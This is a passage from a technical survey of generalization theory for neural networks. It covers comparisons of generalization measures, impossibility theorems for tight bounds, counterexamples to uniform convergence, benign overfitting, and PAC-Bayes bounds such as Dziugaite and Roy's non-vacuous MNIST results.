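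The score is Kendall's rank correlation. For each pair of networks, a measure gets +1 if it puts their generalization gaps in the right order and −1 if it doesn't, and the score is the average over all pairs. A score of 0.4 means that 70% of pairs are in the right order. Jiang and colleagues noticed that a measure could score well using only a network's depth. With random guesses between networks of equal depth, it would score 0.362. They therefore added a controlled score, which compares only networks that differ in a single setting and then averages over the seven settings. The depth-only measure gets 0.11 on the controlled score.

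| Measure | All pairs | Controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Distance from initialization | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| PAC-Bayes measure | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Gradient noise at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Sharpness relative to weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| True gap plus random noise | 0.714 | 0.487 |

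The path norm combines the products of the weights along every path from input to output. Sharpness depends on how much one can change the weights, in the worst direction, before the training error reaches 10%. For comparison, the last row shows the correct answer with added noise that has a standard deviation of 0.02.

The spectral bound did worst. It put only about 23% of pairs in the right order, so reversing its ranking would have been more accurate than any real measure in the table. Depth accounts for much of this. Deeper networks had smaller gaps in this collection, but each extra layer adds a factor to the product. Dropout also reduced the gap while increasing the norms. The result doesn't contradict Bartlett and colleagues, who had changed the data and kept the network fixed, because a quantity can track the difficulty of a dataset and still be misleading about the choice of network.

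Sharpness performed well, and Jiang and colleagues recommended further work on it and on PAC-Bayes measures. They noted that their study was limited to small convolutional networks and two image datasets, without data augmentation.

Dziugaite and colleagues objected to the averaging because an average can hide a complete failure, and they argued that a theory of generalization should hold everywhere it is meant to apply. They collected results from thousands of training runs on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with ten random seeds per setting, and compared pairs of settings that differed in one respect, such as depth 2 against depth 3. For each pair, they recorded how often a measure predicted the wrong direction of change in the generalization gap, ignoring differences too small to distinguish from noise. They then looked at the worst pair.

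Each of the 24 measures had at least one pair of settings on which it was wrong every time, whereas a coin flip would be wrong half the time. This standard is severe because a single bad pair fails a measure, so the breakdown by setting is more informative. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data, although some products of Frobenius norms increased with more data in shallow, narrow networks. Most measures failed to predict the effect of depth in most cases, though a few PAC-Bayes measures were partial exceptions. The effect of width could barely be tested, because width changed the generalization gap so little that only 328 of 4,000 comparisons passed the noise filter. The two studies partly agree on average performance, with the path norm and the PAC-Bayes flatness measures doing well in both and the spectral measures doing badly.

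The path norm did worse in a more recent re-test. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. With stochastic gradient descent and momentum, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and no longer rose or fell consistently. Cutting Adam's learning rate to a tenth raised the path norm back above 100,000, but the test error barely changed.

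Zhang and Louis also prove that this kind of instability can be arbitrarily large in networks with normalization layers, where the scale of the weights doesn't affect the output. For any ordinary training run, there is a second run with an exponentially increasing learning rate that computes the same function at every step but with ever larger weights. A measure that depends on raw weight size can therefore grow by orders of magnitude while the predictions stay the same.

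The PAC-Bayes measure that had done well in 2019 was steadier under such changes. But unlike the spectral bound, it took almost the same values on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although CIFAR-10 is much harder. A measure based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training data ordered the three datasets correctly and stayed close to the true error. However, Zhang and Louis computed it with an infinite-width approximation, so it cannot reflect the optimizer or any feature learning.

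The optimizer influences which network training finds, so one could argue that a good measure should react to it. Zhang and Louis accept this when the predictions change, but they object to measures that change greatly while the predictions and test error stay the same. The evidence that this happens seems solid, at least for image classifiers of this kind.

### Why no such bound can always be tight

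In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved that no bound computed only from the training set and the trained model can be uniformly tight in the overparameterized setting. A uniformly tight bound is close to the population risk for every learning algorithm and every data distribution. "Overparameterized" here means that there are too few examples for any algorithm to learn every distribution under consideration.

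The proof needs only a small example. Take 1,000 images that the hypothesis class can label in every possible way, and let coin flips decide the true labels. The training set has 500 examples, so at least 500 images remain unseen. Compare two algorithms:

- The lucky algorithm always returns the true labeling, because somebody happened to build it in. Its population risk is 0.
- The random algorithm returns an arbitrary labeling that agrees with the training set. It gets about half of the unseen images wrong, so its population risk is at least about 25%.

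Both algorithms fit the training data perfectly. Given the training labels, every labeling of the remaining images is equally likely to be the true one and equally likely to be the random algorithm's choice, so nobody who sees only the training set and the returned function can tell which algorithm produced it. Any estimate of the risk must therefore miss by at least 12.5 percentage points in one of the two cases. An upper bound that is valid for the random algorithm is about 25 points too high for the lucky one.

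For a class with VC dimension v and n training examples, where n is at most v/2, no estimate is guaranteed to come within (v − n)/(4v) of the population risk with probability much above one half. That distance is 1/8 when n is v/2 and approaches 1/4 as v grows with n fixed. Gastpar and colleagues believe that the theorem covers the VC, Rademacher, spectral-norm, path-norm and sharpness bounds when applied to large networks, but they acknowledge that others may interpret those bounds differently.

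A bound that uses knowledge of the training algorithm might avoid this problem. Once we know that the lucky algorithm ignores the data, we can easily assess it by applying Hoeffding's inequality to its single fixed function. For algorithms that do learn from the data, Gastpar and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the class, an algorithm that learns part of the class well has no bound that is tight across all distributions.

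Their example uses parity functions, which output 1 if an odd number of bits in some fixed subset of the input are 1. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. With fewer examples than input bits, several parity functions fit the data. Suppose an algorithm returns a member of a certain family of parity functions whenever one fits. It can find the true function and have a risk of 0 if that function belongs to the family, but if it doesn't, a member may still fit the sample by coincidence and have a risk of 50%. The training set can be the same in both cases, so even someone who knows the algorithm can't always tell which risk applies. For such algorithms, no estimate comes within 25 points of the risk with 86% probability on every parity function. In a similar problem with 11 classes, no estimate comes within 45 points with even 60% probability, while choosing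 between the two possible risks by coin toss would be right 50% of the time.

The theorems don't apply to bounds that use held-out data, which is extra information. They concern the worst case over distributions, including ones where labels are unrelated to images, so a bound could still be tight for gradient descent on photographs and loose elsewhere. A bound that is loose by 25 points also isn't necessarily vacuous. For a ten-class network with a true error of 14%, a guarantee of at most 39% error would be far better than guessing. The theorems therefore can't explain why some bounds are far above 100% or grow with the training set. They imply that a uniformly tight bound needs an explicit assumption about the data or the algorithm, and Gastpar and colleagues recommend that authors state one.

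Stability is one candidate for such an assumption. A sequel by Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (2025), requires bounds to be accurate on average over a fixed family of distributions instead of on every distribution. Algorithms whose inductive biases make them unstable still have no tight bounds, but algorithms whose loss changes little enough when the data change do have them. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes a way to check stability by computer instead of assuming it. Formal verification software computes a region guaranteed to contain the weights training can reach, and a new inequality extends the result from one sample to the whole distribution. This gives a bound on the expected generalization gap after a constant number of training runs, which is non-vacuous if the region is bounded.

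## Uniform convergence and a proof that it can fail

The norm-based bounds that grew with the training set on MNIST all rely on uniform convergence over some class of networks. Nagarajan and Kolter, who reported those measurements, proved in the same paper that choosing a better class cannot always fix such bounds. In some simple problems, even applying uniform convergence to the smallest class that could still give a guarantee produces a bound close to 100%, while the true error is close to zero.

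### The smallest useful class

Fix a learning algorithm, a distribution and a sample size n. A bound that holds with probability 1 − δ may ignore some unusual training sets. So choose a collection T of training sets with total probability at least 1 − δ, and let H_T contain only the functions that the algorithm returns on the training sets in T. This leaves out every network that gradient descent could reach on other data but does not reach here. The uniform convergence bound for this choice is

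max over h in H_T and S in T of | population risk of h − empirical risk of h on S |

Nagarajan and Kolter define the tightest algorithm-dependent uniform convergence bound as the smallest value that any choice of T can give. Computing it would require full knowledge of the distribution, which nobody has in practice. But every other two-sided uniform convergence bound for the same algorithm is at least as large, so if this one is too large to be useful, the others are too.

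The maximum runs over h and S separately. To guarantee that a trained network generalizes, we only need to compare each h with the training set that produced it. Uniform convergence also requires comparing h with the training sets that produced all the other functions in the class, and the proof uses these extra pairs.

Theorem 3.1 in the paper concerns a linear classifier whose inputs contain D coordinates of pure noise. For any ε > 0 and δ < 1/4, if D is large enough, the generalization gap is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, yet the tightest uniform convergence bound is at least 1 − ε. It is enough for D to grow in proportion to the larger of n · ln(n/δ) and n · ln(1/ε).

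### A linear classifier with a million noise dimensions

Each input in the example has a signal part and a noise part. The signal part has a few coordinates and equals 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part has D coordinates, each drawn from a Gaussian with variance 32/D regardless of the label, so the squared length of the noise part is close to 32.

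The classifier predicts the sign of ⟨w, x⟩. Its weights start at zero, and training takes one gradient step of size 1 that increases y⟨w, x⟩ for every training example, which adds y·x to the weights for each one. The signal parts all point in the same direction, so the signal weights become 2nu. The noise weights become the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

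Let n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, and call y⟨w, x⟩ the score, which is positive when the prediction is correct. The signal adds 2nu · 2u = 4 to every score. A training example's own noise vector is part of the weights, so it adds its squared length, 32, to that example's score. The other noise vectors in the weights are nearly orthogonal to it, and together they add a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1. For a fresh example, the noise adds only a random amount of this size.

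Each training example has a twin with the same signal and label but the opposite sign on every noise coordinate. For the twin, the 32 counts against the correct answer.

| Input | Signal | Own noise vector | Other noise vectors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | +32 | 0 ± 1 | about 36 |
| Fresh example | 4 | none | 0 ± 1 | about 4 |
| Twin of a training example | 4 | −32 | 0 ± 1 | about −28 |

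A fresh example's score is below zero only if the noise is about four standard deviations below its mean, which happens for about 4 examples in 100,000. The classifier therefore has an empirical risk of 0 and a population risk of about 0.004%, but it misclassifies all 1,000 twins. (The constants in the published proof require a D of at least about 12 million for this n, but the direct calculation shows that a million is enough.)

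Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the twin set has exactly the same distribution as the training set. A bound may ignore unusual datasets, but it therefore cannot ignore most twin sets, even though the chance of drawing 1,000 fresh examples that a single fixed classifier gets wrong is practically zero. Let δ be 5%. At most 5% of training sets are outside T and, because the distributions match, at most 5% have a twin set outside T. At least 90% of training sets are therefore in T together with their twin sets, and almost all of these behave as in the table. For any such training set, the trained classifier is in H_T and the twin set is in T. The classifier's population risk is 0.004% and its empirical risk on the twin set is 100%, so the bound is at least 99.99%.

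In the terms Nagarajan used to explain the union bound, each classifier has a tiny set of unlucky samples. But nearly every sample is unlucky for some classifier, namely the one trained on its twin set, so a single 5% allowance shared by all classifiers can't cover all the unlucky samples.

Pruning the class further wouldn't help, since we can already choose T so that every function in H_T has population risk near zero. Nagarajan and Kolter also show that a bound whose value can vary by function fails for most training sets, because the trained classifier can usually be paired with its own twin set.

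The example also shows how a norm can grow without harming predictions. The length of the weight vector is about 6√n, mostly because of the noise weights. A standard norm-based bound divides this length by √n, which leaves a constant.

This is consistent with the classical theorem that a finite VC dimension implies uniform convergence. Linear classifiers on these inputs have a VC dimension of about a million, so uniform convergence holds once n is far larger than that, but the classifier already generalizes with 1,000 examples. Unrealistically, its error rises with n if D stays fixed, reaching about 2.4% at n = 4,000. Nagarajan and Kolter attribute this to the signal being too easy to learn. If the classifier also had to estimate the signal's boundary from data, the total error would fall with n as long as D was large enough.

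### Two hyperspheres

Nagarajan and Kolter looked for the same effect in a neural network trained in the ordinary way. They drew points from two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, both centred on the origin, with radii 1 and 1.1. A network with one hidden layer of 100,000 ReLU units had to tell which sphere a point was on. They trained it by stochastic gradient descent in batches of 64 until it classified 99% of the training points with a margin of at least 10. The training sets ranged from about 4,000 to 65,000 points, and no coordinate was pure noise.

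The test error fell roughly as 1/√n. To build the bad dataset, Nagarajan and Kolter moved each training point straight outwards or inwards onto the other sphere and switched its label. The points are uniformly distributed on both spheres, so the new dataset has the same distribution as the training set. The network misclassified all of it, even when trained on about 60,000 points. The reason seems to be the shape of the decision boundary. In plots, the boundary bends far enough near a training point that the nearest point on the other sphere gets the same label, but near a random test point it usually runs between the spheres.

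This result depends on the settings. When the outer sphere had radius 2, the network made no errors on either the test data or the bad dataset, so the argument no longer applied. The network also made fewer errors on the bad dataset when n was too large relative to the width and input dimension. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest informally that the boundary may still be bent in these cases, but not enough to reach the other sphere. If so, bounds that must hold for many distributions at once might still fail, because the errors would return if the spheres were closer together.

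They conjecture that overparameterized networks in general learn a boundary that is simple overall but has many tiny distortions near the training points. The distortions would be too rare to affect the test error but would ruin uniform convergence. The linear example proves that this can happen and the spheres show it in a trained network, but neither establishes that it happens in image classifiers. A related theorem shows that uniform convergence can also fail for an infinitely wide network with exponential units, in which training changes only the output weights, even if the number of noise dimensions grows only like ln n.

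### A failure in one direction

All these counterexamples pair a good classifier with a dataset on which it does badly. Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, object that performance on such a dataset underestimates the classifier's accuracy, which is an obstacle to proving that a classifier is bad. Proving that a classifier is good only requires ruling out functions with low empirical risk and high population risk, and the counterexamples contain none.

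*On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) shows that the twin argument can't be extended to one-sided bounds, which limit only how far the population risk exceeds the empirical risk. If an algorithm generalizes well, let T contain the training sets on which it does. Every function in H_T then has a low population risk, so the one-sided bound is small. In the linear example it would be about 0.004%. No theorem of this type can therefore rule out one-sided uniform convergence. But the bound is circular as an explanation of generalization, because we must know that the algorithm generalizes before we can choose T.

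Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge the restriction, but they argue that existing techniques bound the absolute difference between the two risks and are hard to make purely one-sided. Zhou and colleagues agree about the existing proofs. So the theorem is a serious objection to the bounds theorists had been proving, but it does not rule out every argument that one might call uniform convergence.

PAC-Bayes bounds are usually one-sided, and they apply directly to a network with randomly drawn weights. Nagarajan and Kolter studied two common ways of converting them into bounds for a single fixed network and found that both are still limited by two-sided uniform convergence. For one of these conversions, they prove that the bound in the linear example is at least about 0.22. That is very loose for a classifier with almost no errors, but it is below the 0.5 error rate of random guessing, so this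 result alone doesn't show that the bound is vacuous. The result also doesn't cover PAC-Bayes bounds for networks that keep their random weights.

The theorem doesn't cover explicit regularization either. Nagarajan and Kolter note that uniform convergence might still work for gradient descent with weight decay, for example. They set this case aside because networks also generalize without explicit regularization.

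### Surrogate predictors

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied that one can apply uniform convergence to a different predictor. Let h be the trained predictor and Q a surrogate, a similar predictor that depends less closely on the training data. Then

gap of h = (population risk of h − population risk of Q) + (gap of Q) + (empirical risk of Q − empirical risk of h)

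This holds for any Q. The aim is to find a Q in a class with uniform convergence, which bounds the gap of Q, and to bound the two differences by other means.

In the linear example, setting the noise weights to zero gives a surrogate. It has only a few weights, so even a classical bound on its gap is small for a large enough training set. The surrogate makes no errors on any data and the original classifier makes none on the training set, so their empirical risks are equal. Their population risks differ by 0.004%, but we know this only from the separate calculation about the noise. Nagarajan and Kolter had already considered this surrogate and argued that a bound for it would not fully explain why the original classifier generalizes. Negrea and colleagues accept that uniform convergence then explains only part of the result.

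They analyze a similar problem on strings of bits, where the label depends on whether more than half of the bits are 1. Their artificial learner classifies every input correctly except the mirror images of its training inputs, which have every bit flipped. With 100 bits and 1,000 training examples, it errs on at most 1,000 of the 2^100 possible inputs. But a set of mirror images has the same distribution as a training set, so two-sided uniform convergence fails as before.

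The surrogate discards the first k bits of every training input and fills them in at random each time it makes a prediction. It therefore misclassifies any given mirror image with probability about 2^−k, and uniform convergence holds if k is large enough. With the numbers above, Negrea and colleagues' formula bounds the original learner's expected gap by 1.4 percentage points if the surrogate discards 20 of the 100 bits, and by about 0.001 points if it discards 30.

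Negrea and colleagues point out that if a surrogate doesn't depend on the training set at all, it is just an average over everything the algorithm might return. Uniform convergence then holds trivially, and the decomposition restates the gap without explaining it. The method is useful when the surrogate depends on the training set weakly enough to have a small gap but remains close to the trained predictor. Finding such a surrogate is the main difficulty for deep networks.

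### Benign overfitting

The labels in these examples had no noise. More surprisingly, a predictor can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict well, which theorists call benign overfitting. The simplest setting for it is linear regression. Suppose y = ⟨w\*, x⟩ + noise, where w\* is the true weight vector and the noise has variance σ², and the loss is squared error. No predictor can have a population risk below σ², so the best we can hope for from an interpolating predictor (one with an empirical risk of 0) is consistency, meaning that its population risk approaches σ² as n grows.

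Zhou and colleagues use a version that makes this easy to see. Each input has a few signal features with variance 1 and a very large number d of junk features, each with variance λ/d and no influence on the label. The junk part of an input has a squared length of about λ, and the junk parts of different inputs are nearly orthogonal. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the interpolating predictor with the smallest norm. If the signal weights leave an error of r on a training example, adding r/λ times that example's junk vector to the weights corrects the error and barely changes the predictions on all other inputs. The predictor can therefore use the junk weights to fit the noise in the whole training set with almost no effect on its predictions for new data. Zhou and colleagues prove that the predictor is consistent when d goes to infinity and λ grows more slowly than n.

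A theorem in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019) covers much more general inputs. Let v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. Set aside the k largest and define the effective number of remaining directions as

R_k = (sum of the remaining variances)² / (sum of their squares)

If N directions remain and all have the same variance, R_k is N. Let k\* be the smallest k for which the remaining variances add up to at least a constant times n times the largest of them. As Negrea and colleagues state the result, fitting the noise adds an amount to the population risk that is at most proportional to

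σ² · ( k\*/n + n/R_k\* )

Consistency requires both fractions to go to zero, so there must be far fewer than n large directions and far more than n small ones. These two conditions are also sufficient if the length of w\* and the largest variance stay bounded and the ratio (v₁ + v₂ + …)/v₁ grows more slowly than n.

Suppose there is one large direction and a million small ones with equal variance, and n is 1,000. Then k\* is 1 and R_k\* is 1,000,000, so the expression in brackets is 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002. With only 2,000 small directions it would be about 0.5, and the noise could substantially increase the test error even though the model had about twice as many weights as examples.

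The minimum-norm predictor has an explicit formula, so the proof, unlike the bounds discussed so far, does not need to control a whole class of predictors. It splits the predictor's excess risk into the error it would make with noise-free labels and the error it adds by fitting the noise, and bounds both using theorems about random matrices. Negrea and colleagues reinterpret this as a surrogate argument. They take the minimum-norm predictor fitted to noise-free labels as the surrogate and prove that uniform convergence holds for it. They first claimed this under slightly weaker conditions, but Alexander Tsigler found an error, and the corrected version uses the conditions of the original theorem.

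Deep networks have no such formula, and even in linear regression the result is fragile. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) proves that the minimum-norm predictor is generally not consistent when the true relationship between inputs and labels isn't linear, and concludes that benign overfitting shouldn't generally be expected in linear regression.

### Uniform convergence among interpolators

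Zhou and colleagues report that Mikhail Belkin said in a 2019 talk that there were no uniform bounds tight enough to explain interpolation "and no reason they should exist." They tested this on the junk-feature problem, first considering all predictors whose norm is at most that of the minimum-norm interpolator. The largest generalization gap in this class grows without limit as n increases, so a bound based on the norm alone is vacuous.

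Even if the class is restricted to the algorithm's typical outputs, a two-sided bound is too loose. Suppose there are no signal features, so the labels are pure noise. If we flip the sign of every junk feature in the training set and train on the result, the predictor outputs −y on the original inputs, so its average squared error there is 4σ². Its population risk is close to σ², so a two-sided bound must be at least about 3σ², three times the true risk. Zhou and colleagues prove the same lower bound with signal features present, and for many other interpolating algorithms.

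Their solution is to consider only predictors that fit the actual training set exactly, which excludes the predictor trained on the flipped inputs. The class now depends on the sample, but restricting attention to functions without training errors is an old practice that Leslie Valiant used in 1984, in the paper that founded the theory of learning without noise. Zhou and colleagues proved that among all interpolators with a norm of at most α times the minimum, the largest population risk approaches α²σ², which is the lowest possible risk when α = 1. An interpolator with a norm 10% above the minimum therefore has a risk of at most 1.21σ² in the limit. The original theorem on benign overfitting doesn't give this bound because it covers only the minimum-norm predictor.

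Constants matter here because even a factor of 2 would leave a guarantee of 2σ² with unlimited data. An earlier general theorem gives a bound of the right form, but multiplied by 200,000 · log³ n.

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, proved a bound with the right constant for linear regression with any Gaussian inputs. With high probability, every interpolator whose norm is at most B satisfies

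population risk ≤ (1 + a term that vanishes as n grows) · B² · (average squared length of an input) / n

provided B is at least the norm of w\*. In the junk-feature problem, the minimum-norm interpolator has a squared norm of about σ²n/λ. The average squared length of an input is about λ if λ is much larger than the number of signal features. Multiplying the two and dividing by n gives σ², as it should. A refined version of the bound recovers the benign overfitting theorem for Gaussian data, under slightly more general conditions. The method also works for the interpolator that minimizes the sum of the absolute weights, although Koehler and colleagues' proof of consistency in that case needs the number of features to grow faster than exponentially with n.

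Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem is therefore compatible with a norm-based explanation of interpolation, but the explanation must also use the fact that the predictor fits its training data, and the bound must be exact to leading order. Koehler and colleagues expected a similar bound to hold for non-Gaussian inputs but had not proved one, and applying the approach to deep networks remained an open problem.

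### Bounds that see only the predictor

The conditions for benign overfitting involve the variances of the inputs, which nobody knows exactly. Bartlett and Long asked whether a bound could instead use only the trained predictor, the sample size and δ. They considered bounds on the excess risk (the population risk minus the lowest possible risk) that are valid for a broad set of distributions and don't get much worse when the sample grows slightly. They proved that for every such bound there are Gaussian inputs on which the minimum-norm interpolator's excess risk shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, while for most sample sizes the bound stays above a fixed constant with probability at least 1/2.

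The proof compares two situations. In the first, inputs come from a continuous distribution and never repeat, so the predictor is never tested on an input whose noisy label it memorized. In the second, inputs come from a limited pool a few times as large as the training set. An input that occurred once in training will come up again with a new noisy label, but the predictor will output the old one. Its expected squared error on that input is twice the noise variance, and such inputs make up a constant fraction of the pool. Bartlett and Long arrange the labels so that, after repeated inputs are merged, the training sets have the same distribution in both situations. A bound that depends only on the predictor and n can't distinguish the two situations, so it has to be large in both.

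This result avoids the objection that Bartlett and Long raised against Nagarajan and Kolter, because it concerns guarantees of good performance. It also applies whether or not the bound was derived through uniform convergence. Koehler and colleagues explain why it doesn't rule out their own bound. The bounds it covers can't use the empirical risk, whereas theirs relies on knowing that this risk is zero. They also bound the generalization gap, which for an interpolator includes the noise variance σ². Their formula can therefore approach the population risk without determining how much of it is unavoidable noise.

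## PAC-Bayes bounds and the first non-vacuous guarantees

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) computed upper bounds on error that were well below the error rate of random guessing, for networks with many more weights than training examples. They bounded the average error of a probability distribution over networks, using a type of theorem that dates from the late 1990s.

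### The inequality

A PAC-Bayes bound ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") involves two probability distributions over weight settings. The prior P must be fixed before the data is seen, but the posterior Q can be any distribution chosen afterwards. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, point out that Q need not follow from P by Bayes' rule. P need not express a belief either, because the bound holds for every P and a bad choice only makes it large.

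The distribution Q defines a randomized (or stochastic) network, which draws fresh weights from Q each time it classifies an image. Its empirical and population risks are averages over these draws. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample, every Q satisfies

kl( empirical risk of Q ‖ population risk of Q ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n

On the left, kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) measures how far apart two error rates are. On the right, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of ln(Q(w)/P(w)) over weights w drawn from Q. It is zero when Q equals P and grows as Q concentrates on weights that P considered unlikely. Since kl(q‖p) is at least 2(p − q)², a simpler bound follows:

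population risk ≤ empirical risk + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) )

This is almost the finite-class bound with KL(Q‖P) in place of ln|H|. If P spreads its probability evenly over a finite class and Q puts all of its probability on one function, the KL divergence is exactly ln|H|. With an uneven prior, the divergence is smaller if P gives that function more probability than an even prior would, and larger if it gives it less.

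The kl version is much tighter when errors are rare. With an empirical risk of 0 and a right-hand side of 0.05, it gives a bound of 4.9%, whereas the simpler version gives 15.8%.

### The cost of a weight

Suppose the prior for a single weight is a Gaussian with mean m₀ and standard deviation σ, and the posterior is a Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s. Then

KL = ½ ( s²/σ² + (m − m₀)²/σ² − 1 + ln(σ²/s²) )

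With m₀ = 0 and σ = 1, some values are:

| Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 9.21 |

Moving the mean of a weight's posterior by one prior standard deviation adds little to the KL divergence. Narrowing the posterior adds more, about 2.3 for each tenfold reduction in its standard deviation, and the KL is infinite if the weight has an exact value. With a Gaussian prior, the bound is therefore vacuous for an ordinary network with fixed real-valued weights.

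If the weights are independent under both distributions, their KL terms add up. A weight that can vary as freely as the prior allows without hurting the loss adds nothing. If 1,000 of a network's million weights must stay within about 0.01 of the value 1 and the rest don't matter, the total KL is about 4,605. With 55,000 training examples, the simpler bound then allows a gap of 20 percentage points at 95% confidence. Adding another million irrelevant weights would not change the bound. If all of the original million had to be that precise, the allowed gap would be about 650 points.

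The penalty can also be independent of the parameter count even when every weight has moved. In *Some Generalization Theory*, McAllester (2017) gives the posterior the same unit-variance noise as the prior, so the KL is half the squared distance between their centres. That distance can be small in a very large network, and McAllester notes that one can measure it from the initial weights instead of zero.

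### Dziugaite and Roy's experiment

John Langford and Rich Caruana had used PAC-Bayes bounds on neural networks in 2001, but their networks had two hidden units and were trained on several hundred examples. They changed one weight at a time to see how much noise it could tolerate. In a large network, most single weights have hardly any effect, so this method reveals little about which of them matter. Dziugaite and Roy used gradient descent to find the tolerances for all weights together.

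Dziugaite and Roy turned MNIST into a two-class problem, digits 0 to 4 against digits 5 to 9, and trained fully connected ReLU networks on 55,000 images until they made almost no training errors. They then replaced each weight with a Gaussian centred on its trained value, with its own variance. They used gradient descent to adjust the means and variances to minimize the bound, with a smooth loss in place of the 0-1 loss. Each of the 200,000 steps used a fresh random draw of the weights. Widening a Gaussian lowers the KL term but may raise the training error, so the optimizer widens each one only as far as doing so lowers the bound.

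Dziugaite and Roy centred the prior on the random initial weights, which don't depend on the data. A prior centred on zero gave much worse bounds, partly because of symmetry. Reordering the units of a hidden layer doesn't change what a network computes, so a layer of 600 units has 600! equivalent versions. If the prior treats these versions alike, a posterior that covers all of them instead of one could in principle reduce the KL divergence by up to ln(600!), or about 3,240, but they considered this calculation intractable. Random initialization already picks out one ordering of the units, and they expected training to preserve much of it.

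The prior also needs a variance, and no single value suits every network. The variance can't simply be chosen after training, because the prior must be fixed beforehand. Dziugaite and Roy therefore allowed only the variances 0.1 · e^(−j/100) for j = 1, 2, 3, ..., and gave the jth prior a share 6/(π²j²) of the permitted failure probability. These shares sum to 1, so by the union bound the result holds for all the priors at once. The correction adds 2 ln j + ln(π²/6) to the KL, which is only about 12.5 for j = 400.

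Finally, they estimated the randomized network's training error from 150,000 draws of the weights, allowed for the error in that estimate, and computed the kl version of the bound at 96.5% confidence.

| Hidden layers | Parameters | Test error, original | Test error, randomized | KL | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 600 | 471,000 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 5,144 | 16.1% |
| 1 × 1,200 | 943,000 | 1.8% | 3.5% | 5,977 | 17.9% |
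| 2 × 300 | 326,000 | 1.5% | 3.4% | 5,791 | 17.0% |
| 2 × 600 | 832,000 | 1.6% | 3.3% | 6,534 | 18.6% |
| 2 × 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 8,558 | 22.3% |
| 3 × 600 | 1,193,000 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 7,861 | 20.1% |
| 1 × 600, random labels | 472,000 | 50.8% | 50.3% | 201,131 | above 100% |

Random guessing would be wrong half the time, so all six bounds for true labels are clearly non-vacuous. The best known upper bound on the VC dimension of the smallest network in the table was 26 million. The KL divergence grows slowly with network size. When the network with two hidden layers is widened from 300 to 1,200 units per layer, the parameter count rises more than sevenfold and the KL divergence rises by 48%.

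The bound also passes the randomization test. On random labels, the KL was 39 times as large as for the same architecture with true labels, and the penalty alone came to 135 percentage points, which makes the bound vacuous. A better optimizer would have found a tighter bound, since returning the prior unchanged would have cut the KL to zero and given a bound just above 50%. The procedure instead returned a distribution that still fitted 89% of the random labels.

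A held-out test still gives a far tighter estimate, about 3%. Dziugaite and Roy acknowledged that they had shown only that some generalization was provable from the training data, and had not explained the full extent of the networks' success.

### Which network the bound covers

The 16.1% bound applies to the randomized network, which made nearly twice as many test errors as the original one. The original weights were closer to the centre of the posterior than any of 10,000 random draws, which makes it plausible that the guarantee is informative about them but doesn't prove it. An average error of at most 16.1% implies that no more than half of the drawn networks have an error above 32.2%, and the original could be one of them. A majority vote over the distribution is deterministic and errs only where at least half of the networks do, but its error is only guaranteed to be at most 32.2%.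 Common ways of converting the bound to a fixed network are subject to the limits that Nagarajan and Kolter proved.

Dziugaite and Roy hypothesized that gradient descent finds good solutions when a large volume of nearly equally good solutions surrounds them. They used their posterior to show that such a region surrounds each network they trained on true labels. Why gradient descent ends up in these regions remained an open question.

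### Learning the prior from data

The prior must be independent only of the examples that enter the bound. One can therefore train a network on part of the data, centre the prior on it, and compute the bound on the rest. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues did this on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with all ten classes. They trained the posterior on all the training data, using objectives derived from tighter PAC-Bayes inequalities. These are the results for one of their objectives:

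| Network | Centre of prior | Test error of that centre | Test error, randomized network | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | random weights | 87.92% | 9.21% | 31.55% |
| MNIST, fully connected | trained | 2.02% | 2.02% | 2.79% |
| MNIST, convolutional | random weights | 94.78% | 5.13% | 21.65% |
| MNIST, convolutional | trained | 1.04% | 1.04% | 1.55% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | trained on 35,000 images | 14.90% | 14.63% | 18.06% |

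The trained priors bring the bounds close to the test errors, even for a CIFAR-10 network with about 13 million parameters. But almost all of the learning now happens while the prior is being trained. On MNIST, the convolutional posterior is no more accurate than the network at the centre of its prior. On CIFAR-10, the posterior is more accurate by about a quarter of a percentage point.

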